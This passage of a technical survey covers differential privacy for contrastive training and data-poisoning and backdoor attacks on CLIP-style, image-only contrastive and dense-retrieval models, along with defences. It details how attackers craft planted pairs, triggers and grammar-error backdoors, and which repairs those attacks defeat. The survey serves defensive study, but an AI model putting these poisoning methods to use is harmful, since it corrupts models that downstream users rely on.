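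If a trainer overlooks this and adds noise for a sensitivity of C, training will go well but the stated ε will be false. In *Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders with Term-wise Gradient Aggregation*, Takahashi, Takagi and colleagues (2020) warned of the same mistake with networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data. Some of these networks add a penalty computed from the whole batch, which makes the sensitivity grow in proportion to the batch size. Takahashi and colleagues caution that good results may simply reflect information leaking through the penalty.

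Adding enough noise to match the larger bound keeps the guarantee but removes the benefit of a large batch, because the noise then grows with batch size as fast as the signal can.

The DP-CLIP method in *Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead clips the gradient of the whole batch. The clipped gradient has a length of at most C with or without the extra record, so the sensitivity is at most 2C for any batch size. However, C also limits the combined signal from all the records, so the maximum length of the clipped gradient is the same for a batch of 10,000 pairs as for a batch of ten.

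DP-CLIP did well in its own tests, which fine-tuned an already trained CLIP model on labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 88.3% before fine-tuning, 95.1% after fine-tuning without privacy, and 94.0% after fine-tuning with ε = 0.5. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 88.9% at the same ε, compared with 93.8% without privacy. These are fairly easy tests of contrastive training, since the model only had to choose among ten classes. When Kong and colleagues trained image models from scratch with whole-batch clipping, the training loss barely fell, even when they varied the batch size and clip norm.

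### Clipping each similarity

Kong and colleagues looked for something to clip that does not depend on the rest of the batch. The gradient of a contrastive loss is a weighted sum over all combinations of a photograph i and a caption j:

batch gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ∇sᵢⱼ

Here ∇sᵢⱼ describes how the similarity of photograph i and caption j changes with the model's parameters. It depends on those two items and the model alone. The weight wᵢⱼ is the softmax weight, minus 1 for a true pair, and it carries all the dependence on the batch. Their method, Logit-DP, clips every ∇sᵢⱼ to length C and leaves the weights as they are. (A logit is a score that goes into a softmax.)

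They prove that the sensitivity is then at most

(G₁ + G₂ + (n − 1)L) × C

where n is the batch size including the new record. G₁ limits the total size of the weights in the new record's own row of the similarity table. G₂ limits the total weight that the new caption takes as a negative in all the other rows. L limits how much the existing weights in any one of those rows can change to make room for it.

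For InfoNCE, suppose the new caption has a share p of each row. The weights in its own row then have a total size of 2(1 − p). Its weights as a negative in the other n − 1 rows add (n − 1)p. The existing captions' shares in each of those rows fall by a total of p, which adds another (n − 1)p. The total is 2(1 + (n − 2)p).

The share p is largest when the new caption has a similarity of 1 and all the others have −1, which gives p = e²/(e² + n − 1). The bound is therefore

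2(1 + (n − 2)e²/(e² + n − 1)) × C

As the batch grows, the largest possible share shrinks at about the rate at which the number of rows rises, and the bound levels off at 2(1 + e²), or about 16.8, times C. (The proof uses the same similarities for the new record's own row as for the others. Letting them differ adds less than 2C, and only about 0.001C in a batch of 10,000.)

The method also works for a loss that penalises the squared similarity of non-matching items, averaged over the negatives. The bound for this loss is 6C, because every negative has the same small weight in the average, so no single negative can dominate a row.

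Kong and colleagues compared Logit-DP with whole-batch clipping on CIFAR-10 at ε = 5. On a small network, the two performed about equally, at 82% and 83% of the accuracy of a model trained without privacy. On ResNet18, a larger standard network, Logit-DP reached 73% and whole-batch clipping 60%. Logit-DP's main drawback is computation, since a batch of n pairs has n² similarities, or 100 million for a batch of 10,000. In a later CIFAR-10 comparison by Li and colleagues, Logit-DP took 60 hours and whole-batch clipping took 48 minutes.

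### The same bound with a temperature

The loss in Kong and colleagues' proof has no temperature, which amounts to setting it to 1, while contrastive models usually train at much lower values. Dividing the similarities by a temperature τ makes the scores run from −1/τ to 1/τ, so e² becomes e^(2/τ). The gradient also gains a factor of 1/τ. What follows is a calculation from the lemma, not a published result:

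(2/τ)(1 + (n − 2)e^(2/τ)/(e^(2/τ) + n − 1)) × C

| Temperature | Bound for a batch of 1,000, in units of C | Bound for a batch of 32,768, in units of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 211 | 222 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 655,000 |
| 0.07 | 28,500 | 936,000 |

The bound levels off only when the batch is much larger than e^(2/τ). At a temperature of 0.07, e^(2/τ) is about 2.6 × 10¹², more than 6,000 times the 400 million pairs in CLIP's training set. At any practical batch size n, the bound therefore grows almost in proportion to n. With a batch of 10,000 at this temperature, a trainer who used 16.8 would add about 17,000 times less noise than the bound requires.

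Dividing the similarities by τ before clipping their gradients would remove the factor of 1/τ from the bound, but not the exponential. At τ = 0.07, the bound would then be about 2(n − 1)C. Since n is B + 1, this is 2BC, almost the same as the (2B + 1)C of per-example clipping. At low temperatures, Logit-DP's guarantee therefore has almost no advantage over that of per-example clipping, the method it was meant to improve on.

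One very hard negative can, in principle, take nearly all the weight in every row at once. At a temperature of 1, a caption that is 0.2 more similar to a photograph than the photograph's own caption gets 55% of the two captions' combined weight. At a temperature of 0.07, it gets 95%. The worst case requires a single caption that lies close to every photograph while all the other captions lie far away, which is hard to imagine in a trained model with varied photographs. A privacy guarantee still has to cover that case. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls all of the data except the protected record, and who could therefore choose the surrounding records to make the effect as large as possible.

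### Comparing and clipping within groups

DP-GCL, which Li and colleagues released in April 2026, avoids the problem by using the random groups described earlier for both comparison and clipping. It clips each of the K group gradients to length C and adds them, so a new record changes the sum by at most 2C. This bound holds at any temperature because the clipping comes after the softmax. Takahashi and colleagues had already split batches into separate subgroups to contain their batch-wide penalty.

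The design needs both clipping by group and comparison within groups. If the trainer clips by group but still compares each pair with the whole batch, a new record can change all K group gradients, and the bound on its effect is 2KC. If the trainer compares within groups but clips only the total, the bound is 2C, but the whole signal is again limited to C. Doing both lets the signal reach KC while keeping the bound at 2C.

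| Loss and method | What the trainer clips | Longest possible signal | Bound on one record's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, DP-SGD | Each example's gradient | BC | C |
| InfoNCE, DP-SGD | Each pair's gradient | BC | (2B + 1)C |
| InfoNCE, DP-CLIP | The batch gradient | C | 2C |
| InfoNCE at temperature 1, Logit-DP | Each similarity's gradient | Just under 2BC | About 16.8C |
| InfoNCE over the whole batch, clipped by group | Each group's gradient | KC | 2KC |
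| InfoNCE within groups, DP-GCL | Each group's gradient | KC | 2C |

(C limits a different quantity in each method, so only the ratio of the last two columns is comparable between rows. The signal limit for Logit-DP is a calculation from its weights.)

Li and colleagues tested DP-GCL on eight datasets with ε at 1 and 10. On average, it beat DP-CLIP by 5.6 percentage points in image classification and by 20.0 points in matching images with text. The gains were largest on a dataset of pedestrian photographs with written descriptions. With ε at 10, the correct description was among the model's top ten results 65.9% of the time, compared with 18.5% for DP-CLIP and 15.5% for the model before private training. Either half of the design alone did only slightly better than DP-CLIP, or did worse.

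Logit-DP did no better than DP-CLIP in most of these tests, which seems to conflict with Kong and colleagues' ResNet18 result. Temperature may partly explain this. Li and colleagues trained most of their image models at a temperature of 0.5, where Logit-DP's bound is about 13 times larger than at 1, by the calculation above. They trained their image-and-text models at 0.01. They also ran Logit-DP in small batches to limit computing time.

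DP-GCL leaves each example with fewer negatives. The image-and-text tests split batches of about 8,192 pairs into 512 groups, so each image was compared with about 15 wrong captions instead of 8,191. In Li and colleagues' analysis, doubling the number of groups halves the noise in the average update but raises the upper bound on the error from having few negatives by about 41%. Without noise, accuracy generally rose with group size before levelling off at 128 to 256. Private training worked best with groups of about 4 to 16 pairs because the reduction in noise outweighed the loss of negatives.

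Altered copies of a group's records can serve as extra negatives without weakening privacy, since they change only that group's gradient. They brought modest gains in the tests. Grouping similar records would supply harder negatives, but adding one record could then move others to different groups and the 2C bound would no longer hold, so the grouping has to be random.

DP-GCL still performs well below training without privacy. On the pedestrian photographs, the same measure reaches 87.9% without privacy. On satellite images, a nearest-neighbour classifier was right 53.3% of the time with DP-GCL's embeddings and 89.2% with non-private ones.

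### What the guarantee covers

In all these contrastive methods, a record is one pair. A person who appears in 50 captioned photographs contributes 50 records, so the guarantee for that person as a whole is much weaker. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that trainers can instead count everything from one user as a single record, though this may need a different training method. Li and colleagues state that DP-GCL does not give the same guarantee for a user's combined records.

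The network also must not link records in other ways, such as through batch normalisation. Li and colleagues replaced batch normalisation in their ResNet18 with a layer that normalises each image separately.

The calculation of ε for a whole run also assumes that the trainer draws batches at random, which leaves any given record out of most steps. If someone can put a chosen record in every batch, the true ε is higher than the stated one. The 2C bound still holds for each step, whatever the batch contains.

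### Privacy as a limit on poisoning

If one record can change the distribution of trained models only slightly, a few planted records cannot change it much either. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a theorem. They give the attacker a cost that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, averaged over the randomness in training. If the cost is never negative and training is ε-differentially private with δ at zero, an attacker who changes m records cannot bring it below

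e^(−mε) × the cost with clean data

The proof changes one record at a time, and each change can reduce the cost by a factor of at most e^ε. The attacker therefore has to change at least ln(f)/ε records to reduce the cost by a factor of f. A tenfold reduction takes at least 24 records when ε is 0.1, 3 when ε is 1, and 1 when ε is 10.

The same argument limits a backdoor, because m planted records can multiply the average attack success rate by at most e^(mε). Suppose models trained on clean data show the attacker's chosen behaviour in 0.1% of trials. When ε is 1, three planted records can raise this to 2% at most and six to 40%. With seven, the limit passes 100% and rules nothing out. When ε is 0.1 that takes 70 records, and when ε is 10 a single record is enough. DP-GCL's best results are at an ε of 10, where the theorem would give no useful protection against this attack even if the attacker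 planted only one pair. (Under the definition that DP-GCL uses, altering an existing pair counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.)

A δ above zero weakens the guarantee further. Ma and colleagues show that a finite number of changes can then, in principle, reduce the attacker's cost to zero, which is impossible when δ is zero.

These are limits on the most an attacker could achieve, and the attacks Ma and colleagues built achieved less. One attack tried to pull a simple classifier, trained on 317 points with ε at 0.1, towards a model of the attacker's choosing. The remaining gap, measured as half the squared distance between the two models' parameters, averaged 3.43 when the attack changed 10 points and 1.20 when it could change all of them. In another test, with ε at 1, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records pushed the predicted quality of a poor wine towards a high score. The theorem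 allows almost any result with that many changes at that ε, since e^(−100) is practically zero.

Ma and colleagues could not tell whether the gap between theory and experiment meant the bound was loose or their attacks were weak. They tested two models, both with decomposable losses. Their theorem covers any differentially private training, including contrastive training with a correct sensitivity bound. However, the tests of DP-CLIP, Logit-DP and DP-GCL described above measured accuracy and did not measure resistance to planted pairs.

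## Poisoning contrastive models through planted pairs

An attacker can plant a pair in the training data of an image-and-text model by posting a photograph with a misleading caption on the web. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study how such pairs affect a model like CLIP. Three planted pairs among three million were often enough to make the model misclassify a photograph chosen by the attacker. Most of the evidence suggests that this effect comes from the planted pair's own loss term, in which the pair is the positive. Batch coupling is another plausible cause, since the planted caption also serves as a wrong answer for every clean photograph in its batch.

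### Controlling an embedding instead of a label

The attacker in this study can add a few pairs to the training data but cannot change the training process or any classifier later built on the model. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular photograph, for example as a basketball. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to make the same error on any picture that contains a small patch.

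An attacker who mislabels a photograph in an ordinary labelled dataset chooses the class that the classifier is trained to assign to it. A contrastive model is trained without labels and has separate networks for images and text. If an attacker posts a dog photograph with a caption about basketball, training can lower the loss by moving the photograph's embedding towards the caption's, the caption's towards the photograph's, or both. Only a change to the image network helps this attacker. Even then, the attacker influences only the position of the photograph's embedding, and the attack succeeds only if a later classifier assigns that position the label "basketball".

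Carlini and Terzis paired one photograph with many captions that mention basketball, which they found by searching the training set for the class name. Varying the captions makes the model more likely to move the photograph's embedding, as the attacker wants, because that is simpler than moving the embedding of every caption. The attack worked even though some of the captions described something else, such as a basketball hoop on the side of a house. For a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis also varied the photographs, so that the planted images had only the patch in common.

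They trained models of CLIP's design on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, for 30 passes in batches of 1,024. To use such a model as a classifier, a user embeds a description of each class and picks the one closest to the image's embedding. With three planted pairs, the models put the chosen photograph in the attacker's class, one of 1,000, in 40% of trials. A backdoor took more planted data, working in about 50% of trials with 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset. Neither attack significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

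The backdoor also made the embeddings of patched images more similar. Two random images normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78.

### How much comes from the coupling

Carlini and Terzis contrast the 0.01% of training data they poison with the roughly 1% that earlier backdoor attacks needed. This gap does not show that a coupled loss is easier to poison, because the earlier attackers could not change the labels, while this attacker writes the captions and so has more control. Carlini and Terzis also reuse methods from attacks on ordinary classifiers and state that their results do not depend on the exact training technique.

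Other features of the training could explain the low numbers. Nobody reviews web data by hand, so an attacker can plant pairs that the curator of a labelled dataset might catch. Captions are also loose and noisy supervision. Carlini and Terzis add that contrastive models have a wider gap between training and test accuracy than classifiers, which suggests that contrastive models memorise more individual pairs. These explanations could apply equally to a model trained on the same data with a decomposable loss.

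Planted pairs also rarely meet one another. With 300 of them among 3 million, an average batch of 1,024 contains about 0.1, so a planted pair shares its batch with another only about one time in ten. With three planted pairs, the chance that any two of them ever meet in 30 randomly shuffled passes is about 3%. The 40% success rate therefore cannot depend on planted pairs acting together within a batch. (A sampler that deliberately grouped similar examples would bring them together more often.)

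Each planted pair instead acts as a positive among 1,023 clean negatives. The gradient formula for InfoNCE suggests that, at first, these negatives hardly affect how strongly the pair trains the model. Suppose the dog photograph has a similarity of 0.1 to the basketball caption and to every other caption in the batch. At a temperature of 0.1, the pull on the planted pair is 0.999 of its maximum. Replacing one of the other captions with "a puppy running on sand", at a similarity of 0.6, leaves the pull at 0.999. The same puppy caption changed the pull by a factor of about 130 in the earlier example, where the dog photograph was well matched to its caption. A badly matched pair gets nearly the maximum pull whatever its negatives are, like a badly mislabelled example under an ordinary classification loss.

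The neighbours do affect the direction of the gradient. The puppy caption accounts for 13% of the total push, compared with less than 0.1% for each of the others, so the photograph moves away from a caption that describes it fairly well, which helps the attacker. But if the batch contains a genuine basketball pair, the loss treats the dog photograph as a wrong match for that pair's caption, and pushes the two apart more strongly the closer the attack has brought them.

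Carlini and Terzis also planted 300 backdoor images in datasets of different sizes, and the effect was about the same with 50,000 examples as with 3 million. A batch of 1,024 from the smaller dataset would contain about six planted images, so the attack should have been stronger there if planted images reinforced one another within a batch. This test is not very sensitive, though. In all but the largest datasets, 75 planted images did as well as 300, so the effect may already have reached its ceiling. Souly and colleagues found that attacks on language models, which usually train on a decomposable loss, also need a near-constant number of planted samples regardless of dataset size.

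Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, trained ordinary classifiers and four kinds of contrastive image model on the same poisoned images, which had the trigger on pictures of the target class. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the backdoor succeeded in 25% of trials against the classifier and in 34% to 70% against the contrastive models. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was more vulnerable, with a success rate of 81% compared with 40% to 69% for the contrastive models. Contrastive models were therefore not consistently easier to poison than classifiers.

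### Choosing which images to mark

Image-only contrastive training, as in MoCo, forms each positive pair from two altered copies of one image, so an attacker has no caption to falsify. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who also lacks class labels. This attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the images in a copy of the dataset, then releases that copy for others to train on.

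The trigger should go on images that resemble one another, so that the model learns to treat it as a feature of that kind of image. If the attacker marks images at random, the trigger appears with every class and indicates none of them. Wang and colleagues' selection rule gives every image x a score, where M is the number of images the attacker can mark:

score(x) = total similarity of x to its M nearest images − total similarity of x to the next M nearest

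The attacker then marks the M images nearest to the highest-scoring x. The positive term, before the minus sign, favours a tight group. The negative term penalises a group if the images just outside it are nearly as similar as those inside.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule with each term removed. The victim in these tests used SimCLR, a contrastive method that takes its negatives from the batch.

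| How the attacker chose the images | ImageNet-100: share from one class | ImageNet-100: attack success | CIFAR-10: share from one class | CIFAR-10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 99.7% | 74.5% | 90.4% | 88.2% |
| Positive term only | 38.8% | 1.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Negative term only | 44.4% | 3.3% | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| At random | 1.7% | 1.2% | 10.7% | 14.9% |

On ImageNet-100, the attack failed when either term was removed from the attacker's rule for selecting images. The victim's loss was the same in every row, so this does not prove that a backdoor needs both positives and negatives in that loss. Only the attacker's choice of images changed, and with it the share that came from a single class. The ImageNet-100 attack failed when that share fell below half. On CIFAR-10, choosing images by the positive term alone gave an even larger single-class share than the full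 rule, and the attack still worked well.

In a further test, the attacker knew the labels and marked only images from the class that the full rule had found. The success rate on ImageNet-100 was 75.0%, almost the same as the full rule's 74.5%. The rule therefore helps mainly by finding a single class without using labels.

Changing the victim's training method says more about the role of negatives. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, list BYOL and SimSiam among the methods that learn without explicit negatives. BYOL trains a network so that its output for one copy of an image predicts a second, slowly changing network's output for the other copy. The images chosen with both terms gave a success rate of 72.4% against BYOL on ImageNet-100, close to the 74.5% against SimCLR. On CIFAR-10, however, they reached only 41.4% against BYOL. Negatives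 may therefore strengthen this backdoor on some data, but it can work without them. (BYOL's examples may still affect one another through batch normalisation, which the standard ResNet-18 network in these tests contains.)

### Putting the target and the trigger in one picture

Image-only methods usually make a positive pair by randomly cropping the same image twice, so an attacker can build a false pair inside a single image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, introduced CorruptEncoder, which places an object from the target class in one part of an image and the trigger in another. When one crop shows the object and the other shows the trigger, the loss pulls their embeddings together. The model learns to treat the trigger like the object, and so does any classifier later built on it.

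Zhang and colleagues calculated which layout makes such a split most likely, and the attack worked best at about the proportions they predicted. The attacker needed only three pictures of the target class and 650 planted images, or 0.5% of the training set. Against models trained with MoCo, the attack's success rate ranged from 72% to 96% across four image classification tasks. An earlier attack that put the trigger directly on pictures of the target class had success rates of 1% to 14% in the same tests.

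Localised cropping is a defence that changes how training forms positive pairs. It takes the second crop from close to the first, so the two crops tend to contain the object together, the trigger together, or neither. Attack success fell from 89.9% to 0.9%, although the planted pictures stayed in the data and other images still served as negatives. This is better evidence than the selection test that the positive pair matters to the attack, because the defence changes the victim's training and leaves the poison alone. Localised cropping reduced accuracy on clean images from 61.2% to 56.3%. Training without random cropping also stopped the attack, but accuracy fell to 31.1%.

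Chen and colleagues argue that attacks like CorruptEncoder don't prevent an image's other features from outweighing the trigger. A panda photograph with a trigger still looks like a panda. Their Noisy Alignment attack places a picture of the target class beside an unrelated picture, such as the panda, that carries the trigger. When the two crops fall on different halves, the loss trains the model to associate the trigger with the target class and to ignore the panda.

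They compared the two attacks on ImageNet-100, again with about 650 planted images.

| Victim's training method | Explicit negatives | CorruptEncoder | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | From the batch | 42.1% | 64.8% |
| MoCo v2 | From a queue | 55.1% | 84.8% |
| BYOL | None | 20.4% | 71.4% |
| SimSiam | None | 26.1% | 97.1% |

Noisy Alignment did best against SimSiam, which has no explicit negatives, and worst against SimCLR, which takes them from the batch. CorruptEncoder did better against the two methods with negatives. The four methods also differ in other ways, so the table cannot isolate the effect of negatives. It does show that a strong backdoor does not require them. On CIFAR-10, however, Noisy Alignment did best against SimCLR, at 85.6%.

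CorruptEncoder's results in this table are also well below those Zhang and colleagues reported, even though Chen and colleagues used an improved version of the attack. The two teams used different target classes and test conditions, so success rates from separate papers are a poor guide to which attack is stronger.

Chen and colleagues adapted their attack to CLIP by pairing triggered images with captions that describe the target class. With 250 planted images in a training set of 50,000 pairs, or 0.5%, the attack succeeded every time when the images were unrelated to their captions and 87.1% of the time when they already showed the target class. This difference fits their argument that training should teach the model to ignore everything in the image except the trigger.

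### Making contrastive training fail

An attacker may instead want the whole model to perform badly. He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, suggest that the owners of sensitive images could use such an attack to share them while preventing others from training on them. The attack makes a barely visible change to each image. He et al. train a model and adjust these changes at the same time, both to lower the contrastive loss. The model can then match two copies of an image by the added pattern without learning what the image shows.

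When every CIFAR-10 training image carried a poisoning pattern, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 44.9%. MoCo and BYOL were somewhat more robust, with accuracies of 55.1% and 56.9% under the strongest attack on each.

The attack works mainly through the positive pair. During training, the model came to represent copies of a poisoned image almost identically, while its representations of copies of a clean image could remain far apart. The model appeared to have learned the matching task, but it had done so only for images with the added pattern.

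Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs a large share of the data. With 80% of the images poisoned, accuracy was 72.2%, worse than the 78.6% that He and colleagues got by training on the clean 20% alone. With 20% poisoned, accuracy was 88.1%, about the same as the 87.9% from leaving those images out. A backdoor only has to change how the model responds to a trigger that clean images lack, whereas this attack has to counteract what the model learns from the clean images.

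Patterns designed to ruin ordinary classifiers had much less effect on contrastive training. One of them left SimCLR with 91.3% accuracy, because it works by making labels easy to guess and contrastive training doesn't use labels. Patterns that He et al. designed for contrastive training did transfer to an ordinary classifier when all the images in a class had the same pattern, reducing its accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

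The most effective defence tested was to delete random pixels from each image and estimate the missing values from the rest. This raised SimCLR's average accuracy under two versions of the attack from 57% to 87%.

### Why defences for classifiers transfer badly

In ordinary training, poisoned examples tend to be detectable in two ways. A trigger is simpler than a real object, so the model learns it quickly and the loss on poisoned examples drops early. Their embeddings also tend to form a cluster separate from the target class, even though they share its label. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang et al., 2023) found neither sign reliable in contrastive training. The loss on poisoned images fell at about the same rate as on clean ones, and the poisoned images' embeddings overlapped with those of the target class.

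They attribute this to the lack of labels. In ordinary training, the label links the trigger to the target class, so the model can ignore the rest of a poisoned image. Without labels, the image has to keep enough of its real content for the model to place it near the target class. A stronger trigger can therefore make the attack less effective. In one test on SimCLR, enlarging the patch from 5 to 10 pixels across reduced the attack's success rate from 57% to 0.1%.

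Defences built on those two signs did much worse as a result. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the examples whose loss falls fastest. When it flagged 1% of the training data, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned examples in ordinary training but only 2.4% in contrastive training. Flagging at random would catch 1%. Coupling may contribute to this failure, because an example's contrastive loss also depends on which negatives are sampled with it. Li and colleagues did not test that separately.

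A method called SCAn looks for signs that one class contains two distinct groups. When the trigger was a change to the image's frequencies, SCAn caught 68% of poisoned images in ordinary training and 28% in contrastive training, while wrongly flagging 2% of clean images. The gap was smaller when the trigger was a visible patch, with 86% caught in ordinary training and 77% in contrastive training.

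STRIP tests an input to a trained classifier by superimposing other images on it and checking whether the prediction changes, since a strong trigger should keep it the same. Against the contrastive backdoor, STRIP caught 1.1% of triggered images while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones, which is barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues had more success looking for dense clusters, since triggered images formed an unusually tight group among the embeddings even though it overlapped with the target class. Removing the densest clusters from a dataset with 1% poison removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones. After retraining, the backdoor succeeded in 13.3% of trials, down from 98.3%. With a stricter definition of a cluster, the filter removed only 0.4% of the clean images but missed about 100 of the 500 poisoned ones, enough for the backdoor to succeed in 43.8% of trials.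 Pruning the parts of the network most sensitive to small changes in their input reduced that success rate to 12.6%, with clean accuracy at about 80%.

### Repairing and protecting CLIP

A user who downloads a trained CLIP model usually cannot filter its training data, so many defences try to repair the finished model. *CleanCLIP* (2023) fine-tunes the model on clean image-and-text pairs with the usual contrastive loss and two more losses, one that compares each image with an altered copy of itself and one that does the same for each caption. The image and text networks then each learn partly from their own kind of data, which weakens the false association between the trigger and the target caption. The method reduced the success of several backdoor attacks without harming performance on clean images.

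Later work found that CleanCLIP's effectiveness depends on the type of trigger. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) argues that CleanCLIP fails when the trigger is unrelated to the alterations used in fine-tuning, and demonstrates this with a striped trigger. It finds that RoCLIP, another defence for CLIP, has a similar bias towards certain triggers. *CleanerCLIP* (2024) reports that fine-tuning defences also fail against covert attacks such as BadCLIP.

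Two attacks are called BadCLIP. One (*BadCLIP*, 2023) adapts the prompts and the trigger together, assumes that the attacker knows all of the model's parameters, and keeps a high success rate after CleanCLIP. The other optimises a patch so that triggered images already lie close to the target class's images and captions, which leaves less of a false association for fine-tuning to remove.

In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared several repair methods on the same backdoored models, including some produced by the second BadCLIP attack. The attackers had started from OpenAI's released CLIP models. The table gives attack success rates after each repair for one of the two image networks tested.

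| Attack | No repair | CleanCLIP | Perturb and Recover | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 99.9% | 31.5% | 41.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Blended (pattern mixed into the image) | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP (optimised patch) | 99.9% | 77.5% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| BadVision (faint change to the whole image) | 99.6% | 18.4% | 11.8% | 55.7% | 0.6% |

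BadVision shows how the shape of a trigger can defeat a defence, although it is not a data-poisoning attack because the attacker trains the image network directly. InverTune uses an artificial patch to guess the target class, then reconstructs the trigger and removes its effect. This works against patches, but when Wang and colleagues replaced BadCLIP's patch with a pattern across the whole image, InverTune misidentified the target class "banana" as "screen".

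GARD searches for the changes to clean images that move their embeddings furthest, then trains the model to map the changed images back to their original embeddings. It does this without trying to identify the target or the trigger. The search covers both faint changes to the whole image and changes confined to a patch, and both were necessary. BadCLIP still succeeded in 99.8% of trials when the patch search was removed, and BadVision succeeded in 36.6% when the whole-image search was removed.

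All of these repairs need clean data, and some need a lot. CleanCLIP and Perturb and Recover used 500,000 clean pairs in the table's tests. When Wang and colleagues ran them with the same 20,000 images as GARD, BadCLIP succeeded in 99.9% of trials after either repair. With only 1,000 clean images, GARD left BadVision with a success rate of 87.6%.

Wang and colleagues also designed attacks to survive GARD, and the repair still reduced the attacks' success rate to below 1%. This is encouraging, but CleanCLIP also looked strong in its first tests, and other researchers have had little time to attack GARD, which was published in November 2026.

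SafeCLIP protects the model during its original training. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method separates pairs that are probably clean from risky ones and applies the image-and-text loss only to the clean set, which it gradually expands. While a planted pair remains outside that set, it cannot teach the model its own false match or act as a negative for clean pairs. The method only helps developers who control the original training and cannot repair a downloaded model.

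## Poisoning when examples compete by rank, difficulty or reward

Planted pairs seem to affect contrastive image models mainly through their own loss terms. When a loss makes training examples compete, an attacker can also use a planted item to raise, lower or zero out the gradients of the clean items it competes with. In group-relative reinforcement learning, for example, a gibberish answer that earns no reward makes the model learn more from every rewarded answer in its group. Inspecting the gibberish would not reveal what the model learned, because the model learned it from the other answers.

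### Hard negatives in a search system

Dense retrieval systems embed queries and passages and return the passages that best match the query. Training usually uses a contrastive loss, with the query as the anchor and the passage that answers it as the positive. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) gave such a system a backdoor triggered by grammar mistakes in the query. Ordinary users make such mistakes, so they can set off the backdoor unknowingly.

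Before training, the attacker adds common grammar mistakes to 20% of the training pairs, in both the query and its correct passage. Every query still has its right answer, so a check for mismatched pairs finds nothing, but the model learns to treat shared mistakes as a sign of a match. After training, the attacker adds ungrammatical passages to the collection that the system searches. Long and colleagues planted 10,000 among 21 million passages, or 0.048%. Their abstract reports this figure as the corpus poisoning rate, which does not measure how much training data the attack needs.

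Planting passages in the searched collection can do harm without any change to the training data. In *RAGuard* (2026), poisoning 10% of the collection reduced a retriever's score for finding correct passages in its top five results from 0.282 to 0.259. Long and colleagues planted a much smaller share, which had almost no effect on its own. A retriever trained on clean data returned a planted passage in its top five for at most 0.53% of error-free queries.

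With both steps in place, queries containing errors retrieved a planted passage in the top five results between 8.8% and 52.2% of the time across five question sets. For error-free queries, the rate was below 1.5%.

#### Where the negatives come from

The victim's choice of negatives made a large difference. In-batch negatives are passages belonging to other queries in the batch. For hard negatives, Long and colleagues used BM25, a standard keyword search method, to find passages that closely match the query but do not contain the answer. They compared several mixtures of the two on one of the question sets, and in some runs removed the poisoned passages from the negatives.

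| Negatives | Poisoned passages among them | Attack success with mistakes in the query | Attack success without mistakes | Right passage found without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | Kept | 3.5% | 0.1% | 51.1% |
| 127 in-batch | Removed | 8.4% | 1.0% | 46.4% |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | Kept | 10.3% | 0.3% | 60.9% |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | Removed | 50.1% | 7.2% | 58.0% |
| 127 in-batch, 128 hard | Kept | 12.5% | 0.3% | 59.7% |
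| 128 hard | Mostly clean from the start | 59.9% | 14.5% | 60.2% |

(All figures are for the top five results.)

Long and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to hard negatives being mostly clean. With a fifth of the training pairs poisoned, 127 in-batch negatives include about 25 ungrammatical passages. Each is a wrong answer for the other ungrammatical queries in the batch, so the loss pushes it away from those queries, which works against the association the attacker wants. Hard negatives come mostly from clean text, so they have little of this effect. Carlini and Terzis's planted pairs almost never appeared together in a batch, whereas these poisoned pairs do so in practically every batch and weaken one another.

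Removing the poisoned negatives supports only part of this explanation. In the mixed set-up, it raised attack success from 10.3% to 50.1%, so the poisoned negatives had been weakening the backdoor. Without hard negatives, however, it raised attack success only from 3.5% to 8.4%. Clean hard negatives must therefore contribute to attack success in some way besides being free of poison.

The softmax weights suggest a possible explanation. If every wrong passage is about an unrelated subject, the model can pick the right one by its subject, and the gradient from the pair shrinks before the model learns much from the mistakes. A hard negative shares the query's subject, so the mistakes become a useful extra clue to the right passage. Long and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and the number of negatives also varied between their set-ups.

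The attacker's poisoned negatives weakened the backdoor but also helped to hide it. They served as wrong answers for clean queries, which would teach the model not to return ungrammatical passages for them. Removing the poisoned negatives from the mixed set-up raised attack success on error-free queries from 0.3% to 7.2%.

#### Defending a retriever

Avoiding hard negatives as a defence would make retrieval substantially less accurate. The retriever trained only on in-batch negatives found the right passage for 51% of error-free queries, compared with about 60% for retrievers that also used hard negatives.

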